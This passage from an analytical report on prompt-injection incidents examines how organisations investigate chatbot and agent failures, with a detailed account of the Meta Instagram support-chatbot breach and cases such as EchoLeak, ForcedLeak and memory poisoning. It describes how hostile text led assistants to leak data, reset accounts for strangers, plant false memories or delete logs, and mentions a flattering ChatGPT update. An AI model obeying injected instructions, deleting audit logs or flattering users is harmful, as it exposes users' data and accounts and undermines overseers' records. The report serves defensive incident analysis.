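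Databases can also introduce mistakes when they summarise another organisation's work. The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on Microsoft's research, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that refers to more than 50 companies, but Microsoft had found about 50 prompts from 31 companies. The error is small, but anyone who relied on the monitor to count companies would overstate the number by more than half. The monitor also includes these attempts even though they had no confirmed effect.

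### Is the risk overstated or under-recorded?

Evidence from the public web supports the view that the risk is overstated. Two groups separately searched the same archive for prompt injections and found mostly jokes, notices and advertising, with very few attempts at theft. The models tested rarely obeyed the injected instructions, and when they did, the usual result would have been a spoiled summary. However, a skilled attacker would avoid well-known phrases, so the scans are better evidence that crude attempts at theft are rare than that skilled ones are.

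There is very little evidence on whether attacks through private channels are common or rare. An attacker targeting a particular company doesn't need to leave text on a public page and wait. EchoLeak required one email to one employee, and no scan of the web would have found it. The average of eight pages per million therefore doesn't measure the risk to an organisation that someone has chosen to attack.

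OWASP therefore ranks prompt injection first mostly on the basis of expert opinion. The voters know these systems well, but they have a stake in the ranking, since many of them work in defending these systems and the project's sponsors include security companies such as F5 and WitnessAI. They may still be right about where the threat is heading. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more skilful, because AI systems can now do more that is worth hijacking and attackers can use AI agents to reduce their costs.

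Deployers could largely answer this question from their own logs, particularly if they recorded blocked attempts as well as successful ones. Few publish such figures, and Fullpath did so only after its chatbot had drawn national ridicule.

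## How do organisations trace an incident to its causes?

Chatbot logs are the best evidence of how a particular attack happened, and they would also show how often attacks happen. A chatbot's harmful action may have been caused by a single sentence in a document that someone has since edited or deleted, rather than by the stolen password or code flaw that investigators look for after an ordinary break-in. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that organisations that don't collect prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources may struggle to prove what data an attacker reached or how the attacker manipulated the system.

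### The records an investigation needs

Suppose an online shop finds that its assistant has refunded £400 on a £30 kettle, although the shop's refund limit is £50. The transcript shows a customer asking for a refund and the assistant agreeing. This does not explain much, because the transcript shows only what the customer saw, which was part of what the model received.

The investigator needs the full context as it stood at the time of the incident, including the system prompt, retrieved reviews, tool results and stored memory. A later copy of the reviews is a poor substitute because the reviewer may have changed the text. The investigator also needs a record of where each part of the context came from to tell an injection from a legitimate instruction.

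Version records show whether anything changed shortly before an incident. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which the company attributed to a change in the system prompt. An investigator with only the conversations might have blamed the users or the training data. The example comes from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which sets out what developers and deployers should keep for investigators.

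The tool-call log records the requests the model sent to other software and the responses it received. In the shop's case, the log would show that the model requested a £400 refund and the payment software accepted the request. The investigator also needs to know what permissions were in force then, including whether the software had any limit on refunds. Ezell and colleagues add the state of the tool before and after the event, such as the contents of a shopping cart, and whose credentials gave the agent access.

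Records of outbound traffic show what data left the system. A log of the model's tool calls may not include this, because the program that displays an answer can send data out without a tool call, as in EchoLeak.

These records are rarely in one place. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) advises security teams to check the AI system's own logs, records of users' prompts, the logs of connected applications, and device and network logs. Even then, information may be missing. An agent that operates a web browser may record only snapshots of pages, and Ezell and colleagues point out that these may not show what the user agreed to in an earlier session.

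Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text may show that a model detected an injected instruction and how it handled it. The text is useful evidence but not conclusive, because the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the output.

Complete logs raise privacy concerns because they preserve whatever people told the chatbot, so suppliers delete them. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers agreements to store nothing. Thirty days is short for an attack that nobody notices. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asks security teams to imagine discovering that someone has been exploiting their AI assistant through prompt injection for three weeks. With a 30-day default, an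 investigator would then have nine days to save the earliest records. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that investigators can extend, with longer storage for riskier uses such as making purchases.

### Why repeating the attack may prove little

Running the same conversation again may not show an investigator what caused the incident, because a language model normally chooses each token partly at random. The same context can produce a refund on one run and a refusal on the next.

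If an injection works one time in five, an investigator who reruns it five times will see only failures about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and could easily conclude that the attack was impossible. Twenty reruns would all fail only about 1 per cent of the time. Even fifty failures in a row rule out only success rates above roughly 6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The system may also have changed since the incident, because the supplier updated the model, the deployer edited the system prompt, or a search now retrieves different documents. Reconstructing the incident faithfully requires the same model version, surrounding software and settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. OWASP's *Input threats* therefore recommends recording the model version alongside the output. However, if the deployer rents the model, the supplier may no longer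 offer that version.

Failure to reproduce an attack is therefore weak evidence that it never worked. This applies to reporters' failure to get silly answers from the Chevrolet chatbot a day later, and to the "Not Reproducible" verdict on Permiso's first report to OpenAI.

Replay is more useful for testing an explanation. If the shop still has the full context, it can rerun the assistant on it a hundred times with the suspicious review and a hundred times without. If the assistant grants the refund in 30 runs with the review and in none without it, the review almost certainly made the difference. If the two rates are similar, the investigator should look elsewhere, perhaps at the customer's own messages.

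### From a sequence of events to a cause

Single-incident causal analysis means reconstructing what happened in one event and why. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still at an early stage in AI safety. One of the few examples it gives is a 2024 study by Mylius, which used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports and arranged them in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to a given result.

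Security teams have an established routine for handling incidents in general. OWASP largely follows the cycle popularised by the US standards agency NIST, in which organisations prepare, detect and analyse, contain and recover, then learn from the event. In its current edition, SP 800-61 revision 3 (2025), NIST reorganises the advice around its broader Cybersecurity Framework but still expects organisations to establish the root cause and preserve the integrity and origin of their evidence. This advice is sound for chatbots too, but OWASP warns that their root causes are harder to find because even a model's developers may not be able to explain why it produced a particular output.

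Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Their approach borrows from investigations of industrial and aviation accidents, where analysts expect a chain of causes rather than a single one. System factors are choices in training and design, including the system prompt and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the user's task, the available tools and any hostile text the agent reads. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The researchers stress that this term describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

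For EchoLeak, the scheme classes the failed filters as a system factor, the hostile email as a contextual factor and the model's compliance with it as a cognitive error. This classification cannot show whether the model misidentified the email as the employee's request or distinguished the two and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need Microsoft's activity logs, the model's reasoning and the change records for its defences before they could diagnose the problem more rigorously and judge whether the patch was adequate.

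A deployer deciding what to fix can often make progress without that answer. An investigator lists each step from the text's arrival to the harm, along with the controls that existed, or could have existed, at that step. The investigator then checks whether each control alone would have stopped the harm if everything else had happened as it did. In the shop's case, a better-trained model might have refused the refund, while a ceiling in the payment software would have rejected £400 whatever the model did.

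Often, any of several controls would have stopped an incident. Keeping outside email away from internal documents would have stopped EchoLeak, and so would an approved-site list that excluded sites able to relay data. Testing whether a control would have stopped the incident therefore identifies sufficient remedies, but does not show that the absence of any one of them was the sole cause. Switching the assistant off would always pass this test, so a useful control must also leave the assistant able to do its job, and preferably stop variations of the attack.

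The investigator should then ask why the control was missing. Aviation analysts use a classification that traces an unsafe act back through its preconditions and supervision to the organisation's own practices. If the shop learns that nobody tests limits such as its refund ceiling after a software update, it can prevent them from disappearing again instead of only restoring the missing ceiling.

### The Instagram support breach

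The best-documented case of real misuse for trying this method involves Instagram. In March 2026, its owner, Meta, announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts. The support chatbot could reset passwords and carry out other account maintenance, and its product page promised "Solutions, not just suggestions", according to 404 Media. The outlet's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* broke the story on 1 June, after videos on the messaging service Telegram had shown people taking over accounts by asking the chatbot to attach a new email address.

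The reported victims included the Obama White House account, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that attackers briefly defaced the White House and Space Force accounts with pro-Iranian images. Hackers also claimed to have taken short usernames worth more than half a million dollars in total on resale, but they are the only source for that figure.

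Meta first said publicly that it had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* noted that the statement gave no cause. Meta explained the cause on 5 June in the letters that companies send to state attorneys general under breach-notification laws. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska calls the system High Touch Support and describes it as an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their accounts.

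A locked-out user could ask the tool to email a password-reset link. The attackers supplied email addresses that did not belong to the accounts they named, and the system sent links to those addresses when it should have rejected them. Whoever received a link could set a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the owner's phone. An intruder could then have seen the owner's contact details, date of birth, private messages and linked accounts. Meta said it did not know what information, if any, intruders had accessed.

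The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 17 April as the start of the breach and 31 May as the date of its discovery, 44 days later. They put the number of people affected at 20,225, including 30 Maine residents. Nebraska had 37 affected residents.

Meta calls its total an upper bound, although this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports it as "at least 20,225". The company counted users who had a password reset through the tool, had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts had probably been accessed without authorisation. It acknowledges that the owners may have been responsible for some of that access, so the true number of takeovers should be lower, provided that Meta's records captured every reset. The total excludes accounts that two-factor authentication protected after a reset, so it does not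 measure how many accounts the attackers tried.

Accounts of the breach also conflict on whether two-factor authentication stopped the hackers. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the email address allowed them to complete it. Meta says the second factor blocked them, and the hackers who released the video said the same, according to Krebs on Security. Their version is more credible because the company and its attackers had little reason to coordinate their stories. Tangermann may have meant the one-time code that the chatbot sent to the new address.

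The dates are harder to reconcile. The Decoder reports that Meta shipped an emergency fix on the evening of Friday 29 May, two days before the official date of discovery. Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it identified the exploitation. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that attacks continued after Meta announced a fix. An incomplete fix on Friday followed by a full shutdown on Sunday would explain some of this, but Meta has not said that this happened. Telegram messages seen by 404 Media suggested that the flaw was several months old. Either the senders exaggerated, or the misuse began before 17 April.

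### A tricked chatbot or a missing check?

Most reporters wrote that hackers had fooled the chatbot. Krebs on Security described instructions for tricking it and quoted Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, who compared the attack to the persuasion that fraudsters use on human support staff. Meta instead told the attorneys general that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in "a separate code path" had kept the system from properly verifying that the address matched the account.

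Meta's wording slightly understates the tool's role in the incident. Meta begins the same letter by reporting a vulnerability in "an Instagram account recovery support tool", and it took the faulty code out of service by switching that tool off. The code may have been separate from the language model, but the attackers reached it through the chatbot.

The two versions also describe different actions. In the video, according to Krebs on Security, the attacker had the bot link a new address to the account, and the bot then sent a one-time code there. Meta's letter mentions only a reset link sent to an address that was not on the account. The difference affects the remedy, because checking that an address belongs to the account would not stop an attacker who could first have the chatbot add it. The tool-call log would show whether the chatbot took one action or two, but Meta has not published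 it.

The table applies the same test to the controls that might have prevented a takeover. The answers are inferences from the public accounts.

| Control | Enough to stop a takeover by itself? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Server check against addresses on file before the chat began | Yes | It would reject the attacker's address however the model behaved |
| No power for the chatbot to reset passwords or change addresses | Yes | The chatbot could not start the process, but it would also help fewer locked-out users |
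| Two-factor authentication | Yes, where the owner had turned it on | A new password alone would not open the account |
| Instruction telling the model to confirm ownership | Not reliably | The model might accept a false claim |
| Filter for injected instructions | Probably not | An honest owner with a new email address might send the same message |
| Check on the user's location | No | Attackers reportedly imitated the owner's location |
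| Alert on resets to unfamiliar addresses | Not for the first victims | It could have shortened the 44 days |

The server check is the most useful of these because it would have worked whether the attacker had fooled the model, the model had done its job, or Meta had replaced the chatbot with an ordinary web form. This supports Meta's account of the immediate cause. It also makes it less important than the coverage suggested whether the bot was "tricked", since persuading the bot cannot make a server accept an address that it is programmed to reject.

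Neither version of events excuses the decision to connect the chatbot to account recovery before establishing that the software behind it verified addresses. Both involve a policy gap as this report uses the term. If Meta left verification to the model, it enforced the rule only by instructing the model to follow it. If the verification existed elsewhere and this route skipped it, the control was missing where it was needed.

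A strict check that sends links only to the email address on file cannot help users who are locked out because they have lost access to that address. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security, suggests that Meta built the assistant for tasks that include relinking a lost email address. These users need another way to prove who they are, and their proof has to go to software that can verify it. A chatbot can explain the process and collect the documents without having the authority to approve the result.

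### Does a plain request count as prompt injection?

The messages in the videos contained no elaborate deception. Willison (2026) wrote that this case "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection, a term he coined, and blamed Meta for letting a support bot complete an account takeover in one step.

The attack could also reasonably be classed as a direct prompt injection, even though the instruction was polite. Prompt injection depends on who has authority, not on how strange the words are, as the blue-kettle sentence showed. Meta never authorised strangers to redirect the Obama White House's account recovery, but the chatbot followed a stranger's typed instruction to do so.

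The incident is hard to classify because the model may have followed its instructions. Meta built the tool to send reset links to people who asked for them. If its system prompt did not require proof of ownership, the attack was impersonation, because the attackers lied about who they were and the model carried out an ordinary request. The same lie would have worked on a badly built web form. If the system prompt required the model to confirm ownership first, and the attackers' messages led it to skip that step, "prompt injection" is a fair description.

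The system prompt is not public, so it remains unclear whether the attackers used prompt injection or impersonation. Meta's statement that the tool functioned as intended and the simplicity of the requests both point towards impersonation. The breach is therefore better described as an access-control failure that attackers exploited through a chatbot. Heaton made the same point about De Ceukelaire's tests, in which bots acted for people whose identity nobody had properly checked.

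The sequence of events is a better guide to repairs than a label such as "prompt injection" or "coding bug", which can lead a company to fix the wrong thing. A team that diagnosed prompt injection might buy a better filter or retrain the model, but leave the server able to email a reset link to anyone. If the team diagnosed a coding bug instead, it would fix the address check but might not check what else the chatbot has permission to do.

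### What Meta changed

Meta says it disabled the support tool on the day it identified the exploitation and cancelled every outstanding reset link that the faulty code had generated. It required anyone entering a potentially affected account to authenticate again through a security check, and told users to reset their passwords. Before relaunching the tool, it promised to check addresses against existing account information ahead of any reset. It also began a review of similar recovery systems across its platforms.

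None of the measures in the letter changes the language model, which fits Meta's diagnosis. Of these measures, the promised check passes the test most clearly, provided an attacker cannot add an address beforehand. The Decoder argued that the emergency patch fixed one variant and not the underlying problem. That criticism is fair for the chatbot's wider powers, but for password resets, a properly enforced check would make it largely irrelevant whether an attacker can trick the model.

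The letter leaves out how the bug arose, whether anyone tested this route before launch, and why nobody noticed for 44 days. Sending a reset link to an address that has never belonged to the account is unusual, and ordinary software could have counted such links without analysing the conversations. Meta did not reply when this week in security asked for more detail about what data the hackers might have accessed.

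According to Maine's record, Meta notified consumers on 19 June, almost three weeks after the discovery, although Instagram had reportedly begun sending some users password-reset notices earlier. No lawsuit or regulatory action over this breach appears to have become public by early December 2026, though a regulator could still be making private inquiries.

### What public accounts leave out

For an incident like this one, outsiders depend heavily on a short letter from the company's own lawyer to an attorney general. The letter is valuable because misleading an attorney general is risky, but the company still has every reason to describe the fault narrowly. "A bug in a separate code path" may be accurate and still omit the decisions that made the bug dangerous.

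The hackers' videos have the opposite bias, since the hackers wanted to attract attention and sell stolen usernames. Reporters had to explain the breach before Meta had given a cause, and their most vivid evidence was a video of a compliant chatbot. An analysis based on those reports would probably blame the model, while one based on Meta's letter would blame the server. Mylius used a language model to infer causes from such reports, but this method cannot recover facts that are missing from all of them.

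Ezell and colleagues note that the main public incident databases rely on published or volunteered information and lack activity logs, system details and records of tools. Developers hold that material, but they may not analyse it well and have little incentive to share embarrassing findings. The researchers want regulators to be able to demand this material, with safeguards for personal data and some form of public accountability.

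The best explanations also tend to come from cases without victims. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents. A generative AI system took the action in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24 per cent) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects what they collected, not the risk of using an agent. Few of the harmful cases came from disclosures and demonstrations by researchers, who usually publish how their attacks worked. The public therefore knows far more about the mechanism of EchoLeak, which has no known victims, than about a breach that may have affected 20,225 people.

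An organisation with full access to its records may still be unable to identify the cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its ChatGPT models excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the records, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem in combination. Someone investigating a prompt injection can face the same difficulty when a new model, an edited prompt and an extra tool arrive in one release, although the OpenAI incident was not an attack.

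Hindsight also distorts investigations. Once an investigator knows which route the attacker took, the missing control on that route looks obvious, and the investigator forgets the hundreds of other routes that staff had to consider. A fairer inquiry uses design documents, test results and earlier warnings to establish what people knew at the time. In EchoLeak, Microsoft could plausibly have overlooked that one of its own approved sites would relay data to an outsider. The Instagram case is harder to excuse, because a company that emails a reset link assumes that the address belongs to the account's owner.

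## Which policy gaps recur across the incidents?

Companies as different as a car dealership and Meta lacked much the same controls, which could have stopped the incidents. The fix depends partly on why a control was missing. In some cases nobody had made a rule, in others the rule existed only as a request to the model, and in others software had enforced the rule until something changed.

### No rule, a rule in the prompt, or a lapsed rule

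In most of the cases, no rule covered the step that the attack exploited. Remoteli.io's bot published its replies without any check, nothing stopped the Chevrolet chatbot from agreeing to a price of $1, and Lenovo's systems stored a chatbot's answer without removing the web code in it. Slack AI put a stranger's public message beside a user's private ones, and Gemini could open the windows in a user's home without asking.

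Fewer cases clearly involved a rule that existed only in the prompt. Bing Chat's instruction to keep its codename private is the confirmed example, and DPD's ban on swearing is a probable one. This gap may be more common than it looks, because most system prompts are private, so outsiders can't tell whether the model ignored a rule or nobody wrote one.

Rules lapsed in two of the incidents. Salesforce's list of approved domains still included one whose registration had expired, and Eurostar lost track of a vulnerability report when it outsourced its reporting programme. DPD may be a third case, if a faulty update caused its incident, as the company says.

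Some controls worked but were incomplete. Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one form of link, and Eurostar's filter checked only the newest message in a conversation. Both count here as missing rules because nothing covered the route the attack took. That label is a little harsh, since both companies had evidently thought about the problem. The Instagram breach cannot be classified because Meta has not explained how the fault in its address check arose.

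### Identity checks and access

In the Instagram breach and in De Ceukelaire's tests, systems behind a chatbot acted on an account for someone who had only claimed to own it. The missing rule is that nobody may see or change an account until the account software has verified them, and that nothing typed into the chat counts as proof. The team that runs the login system, not the chatbot team, should be responsible for this rule because it already holds the evidence of who the customers are. It can enforce the rule by making the account software reject any tool call without valid proof for the account in question.

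An agent's access has to be checked at every request. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical agent that looks up account details for customer support. Its deployer approves the agent's access once, at start-up. An attacker who compromises a scheduling add-on then uses the stored approval to reach account functions, and moves on to billing and refunds.

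The agencies also give two examples of assistants with more access than their task requires: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just the user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Gemini's case was subtler because each component had reasonable permissions, but together they allowed too much. An assistant should therefore receive only the data and tools that the current request requires, and lose them when the job is done. The manager responsible for the task is best placed to list what it requires, and the owners of each system can then issue temporary credentials for only those items.

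Someone also has to review an agent's permissions after launch. The agencies describe a purchasing agent whose permissions nobody reconsidered while other agents came to rely on it. An attacker who takes it over can change contracts and approve payments, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes.

### What comes in and what goes out

Neither Copilot, in EchoLeak, nor Slack AI reliably used the source of a passage to limit what the passage could influence. Both needed a rule that every passage carries a trust label, and that software outside the model uses the label to decide what the assistant may do after reading the passage. The assistant's supplier has to build this mechanism. Someone at the deployer then has to decide which sources to trust. The natural person to do this is the data custodian, the term that ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for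 AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, uses for whoever controls permissions for the data and keeps it accurate.

The six agencies recommend that agents "consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions" and that developers arrange the prompt in a clear order of authority. Both measures may help, but this advice is weaker than it looks because, if the model itself assesses the trust level, the rule exists only in the prompt.

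Open outbound channels appeared in EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, Slack AI and ChatGPT's summaries. The rule here is that nothing the assistant produces, including emails and the links and images in its answers, may cause data to reach a destination outside an approved list. Responsibility is divided because the supplier usually controls how answers are displayed, while the deployer controls its own network and any tools it has connected. Each approved destination should have a named owner and a review date, so that nobody can reopen the channel by buying a domain for $5. Software can check the destination when data leaves. The agencies suggest human approval for some outbound traffic, which is practical for an agent that sends three emails a day but not for a chatbot whose every answer might contain a link.

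### Approval and memory

Gemini opened a window because nothing required it to get a person's approval first. A person should have to approve any action with serious or irreversible consequences. The model should not decide which actions those are, because text that can make it open a window can probably also make it classify opening windows as trivial. The agencies leave that decision to designers and operators.

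The owner should be whoever would deal with the consequences, such as the finance department for refunds. The software that carries out the action enforces the rule by holding the request until it is approved. It should show the approver the recipient and amount from the tool call, because an injected instruction may have altered the assistant's description of the action.

The attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Personal showed that memory needs a separate rule. Untrusted content should not be able to create a lasting memory without the user's agreement, and every memory should include its source and date. Most of this is the supplier's responsibility, because deployers can rarely change how an assistant stores memories, although they may be able to switch the feature off. The software that writes to memory can enforce the rule by asking the user, recording the source, and letting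 an administrator delete everything that came from a particular document.

Such a rule would not cover everything. Chu describes MINJA, a demonstration in which researchers planted false entries in an agent's memory just by sending it queries. The attack had a success rate of 98.2 per cent. Suppliers also lack a standard way to show that their memory controls work. In a review of 116 papers, Chu found no benchmark that tested attacks that carry over from one session to another.

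### Updates and outside components

DPD blamed its chatbot's behaviour on an update made the previous day. A change to the model, system prompt, tools or connected sources should go live only after it passes the tests that the original version passed, including injection attempts. The person who approves software releases should be responsible for this rule. The release system can block any version without a passing result and keep the last good version ready to restore.

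A deployer may need to retest after a supplier's update, even if the deployer has changed nothing. According to *AI Insights*, tests and safeguards rarely transfer completely between model versions or suppliers, so an update can weaken an existing control. Deployers therefore need advance notice of updates, and ETSI recommends that developers offer previews and numbered versions for this purpose.

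Outside components cause trouble when nobody at the deployer is responsible for them. Examples include the altered skill that researchers used against Claude and the vulnerable chatbot plug-ins that Landerer and colleagues found on thousands of websites. The Chevrolet dealership was lucky that its supplier, Fullpath, was watching. Deployers can't count on a supplier to do this, so every component needs a named owner on the deployer's staff, an approved version and a next review date.

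The security team can enforce this with a list of permitted tools and versions, so that the assistant cannot load anything else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two reasons not to let an agent choose freely: attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones, and agents select a tool more often when its description is persuasive.

### Researchers' reports and logs

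Mishandling a researcher's report leaves a known flaw open for longer, though it does not cause the injection. Eurostar overlooked the first email reporting its flaw, while Slack and OpenAI each at first found nothing to fix in a report of a working attack. Someone able to test the claim should reply to every report by a fixed deadline, and one failed attempt to reproduce an attack should not be enough to close the report. The head of security should remain responsible even when a contractor runs the reporting programme. Software can do little to enforce this rule, but a manager can send a dummy report every few months to check whether anyone answers.

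Missing logs made several cases harder to investigate. Microsoft 365 Copilot reportedly kept no record of what it had saved to memory. Meta took 44 days to discover the misuse of its support tool, though the company has not said whether the records were absent or unread. The deployer should keep the records an investigation needs, from the full context to the outbound traffic. Its security staff should be responsible for these logs, and its privacy staff should decide how long to keep them. The deployer can enforce this rule by preventing the assistant from acting whenever logging is off.

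The assistant must also be unable to alter the logs. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any deletion request until a person has reviewed it. They also concede that agents' logs are bulky, repetitive and hard to interpret, so keeping them all does not guarantee that anyone will find the important entry.

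### Matching gaps to cases

The table gives one case for each gap. Where a company changed the relevant control but did not publicly name it as the cause, the last column lists the change.

| Gap | Case | Kind | Fix | Who identified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check left to the conversation | Instagram support tool (real misuse) | Unclear | Account software verifies ownership before any reset | Meta named the missing address check; outsiders inferred the chatbot's part |
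| Access beyond the task | Gemini calendar attack (demonstration) | No rule | Home controls available only for requests that need them | Outside researchers |
| No trust labels | EchoLeak (demonstration) | No rule | Outside email kept apart from internal files | Outside analysts |
| Open outbound channel | ForcedLeak (demonstration) | Lapsed | Enforced list of destinations, with regular ownership checks | Outside researchers; Salesforce then enforced a list |
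| No human approval | Gemini calendar attack (demonstration) | No rule | Confirmation that software requires | Outside researchers; Google then added confirmation |
| Unguarded memory | Microsoft 365 Copilot (demonstration) | No rule | User's agreement and a recorded source for each memory | Outside researcher; Microsoft now screens memories |
| Untested change | DPD chatbot (real misuse) | Probably lapsed | Full tests before every update | DPD named the update; poor testing is an inference |
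| Unowned component | Altered skill for Claude (demonstration) | No rule | Approved list of components and versions | Outside researchers |
| Mishandled report | Eurostar (researcher's report) | Lapsed | Named owner and regular dummy reports | Eurostar, for the overlooked email |
| Missing logs | Microsoft 365 Copilot memory (demonstration) | No rule | Log of every memory saved | Outside analysts |

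In only three of the table's ten rows did the operator name at least part of the gap, and all three companies described the fault narrowly. Two of these are the table's only cases of real misuse. In both, no researcher had privately explained the fault beforehand, and the company had to say something to its customers or to the authorities. In the other seven rows, the gap is inferred by outsiders, and the company's own records might show a different cause.

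### How the list compares with official guidance

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. It marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should", and names the parties responsible for each principle. A shop that buys a finished chatbot would usually be a "system operator", and one that adapts the system may also be a "developer". ETSI based its standard on the code and kept most of the wording. ETSI's members adopted the standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it.

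The page introducing the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) includes a promise to update the code to match the standard. Wired-Gov, a public-sector news site, reported that this would happen soon, but the page still listed no update in May 2026. The delay probably matters little, because the two texts are so similar.

Both texts make about half of the list mandatory. Operators and developers must limit an AI system's permissions to what its function requires, assess the risks of external components, and publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Operators must test a system before deployment, and ETSI also requires them to log system and user actions. Other controls are only recommendations, including a record of changes to the system prompt and, in ETSI's standard, new security tests after a major update. The tests that might have caught DPD's fault are therefore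 optional, although both texts require the threats to be reviewed again whenever a setting changes.

The standard has no specific rule on outbound channels, trust labels or what an assistant may save to memory. Its introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but none of its provisions does. The provision on threat analysis lists data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, which are attacks on a model's training data or attempts to extract it. A general requirement to withstand "adversarial AI attacks" covers prompt injection in principle, but a deployer could formally comply without checking where the links in its chatbot's answers lead. ETSI publishes implementation examples in a separate guide, but the duties remain broad.

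The standard's requirement on vulnerability reports also does not cover the failure at Eurostar, which had a published policy but did not answer the report. The standard has no provision on answering reports.

The six agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, matches the list more closely because its subject is AI agents. It covers identity, access, human approval, outside components and logs in detail, and divides the advice among developers, vendors and operators. It addresses outbound channels through human approval and data-loss controls. It offers little on memory beyond monitoring and has no section on handling researchers' reports.

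Its most restrictive advice is that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would exclude recovering Instagram accounts and reading a company's confidential email. The advice is prudent, but it rules out much of what suppliers are selling and gives little help to deployers that have already bought these products.

NIST has offered the least guidance so far. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* sets out a plan to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI. Many organisations already use that catalogue, according to *COSAiS Use Cases*, so the adapted versions should fit their existing routines. NIST plans one version for assistants based on language models and two for agents. By 20 October 2026 it had published a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, such as systems that score credit applications,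 but no draft for assistants or agents. The October update changed the project's name because a presidential order had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

### How many organisations have such controls?

The most detailed figures come from IBM's annual study of data breaches, which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out. The latest edition covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). Ponemon conducted 3,558 interviews across 16 countries and regions (Emerging Europe, *Policy without control*, 2026). Because every organisation in the sample had been breached, the study can't show how common the controls are among organisations in general.

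In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about 21 per cent of the sample reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13 per cent in the previous year's edition (IBM, 2025). Of the organisations with an incident, 92 per cent said they lacked proper access controls for AI, compared with 97 per cent in 2025. Only 40 per cent of the whole 2026 sample used access controls on AI models and data.

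If both questions measured the same thing, these figures mean that about half of the organisations whose breach did not involve AI lacked access controls, compared with 92 per cent of those whose breach did. This is only weak evidence that the controls help, because the questions may have differed and a manager whose AI system has just been breached is more likely to say that its controls were not "proper".

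In 2026, 68 per cent of the sample had no finished policy for managing AI or detecting its unapproved use, up from 63 per cent of the 600 organisations in IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025). The increase came from organisations still drafting a policy. Emerging Europe points out that their share rose from 22 to 33 per cent, while the share with no policy at all fell from 41 to 35 per cent. Each year's sample is different, so the change does not show that any particular company's policies got worse.

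Some narrower measures are closer to the gaps in the table. The share reporting strict approval before deploying AI fell from 45 to 38 per cent, and the share reporting regular audits for unapproved AI fell from 34 to 29 per cent. Testing by simulated attack became more common, rising from 22 to 25 per cent. In 2026, 46 per cent said they secured the credentials that machines and agents use in AI work, which is the closest the study comes to measuring least privilege.

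None of these figures measures whether a chatbot can reset a stranger's password. The access controls in the study include multifactor authentication and permissions based on a person's job, which mainly govern who can access an AI system. A company could have both and still give its chatbot too much access. The published results also don't cover trust labels, outbound channels or memory.

The findings rely on organisations' own accounts of their failings, and Ponemon chose the sample by judgement, so a margin of error can't be calculated. The researchers believe the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, which would tend to make security look better than it is. Emerging Europe adds that IBM sells the identity and security products that its findings support using.

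### Does blaming policy excuse the models?

One objection to this list is that it blames deployers for weaknesses they did not create. Suppliers sell assistants for reading email and documents, then advise customers to assume that this reading may compromise the assistant. Ye and colleagues found that models identify who is speaking partly by how the text sounds, a defect that no deployer created. The method is also biased toward finding gaps. Less access would have prevented almost any of these incidents, so an analyst who looks for a policy gap will nearly always find one.

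The usual reply is that deployers choose what a fallible model can access. Chatbots' vulnerability to prompt injection has been public since 2022, and a company that connects one to customers' accounts knows about it. Among the public chatbots, the harm broadly depended on what the companies had connected to them.

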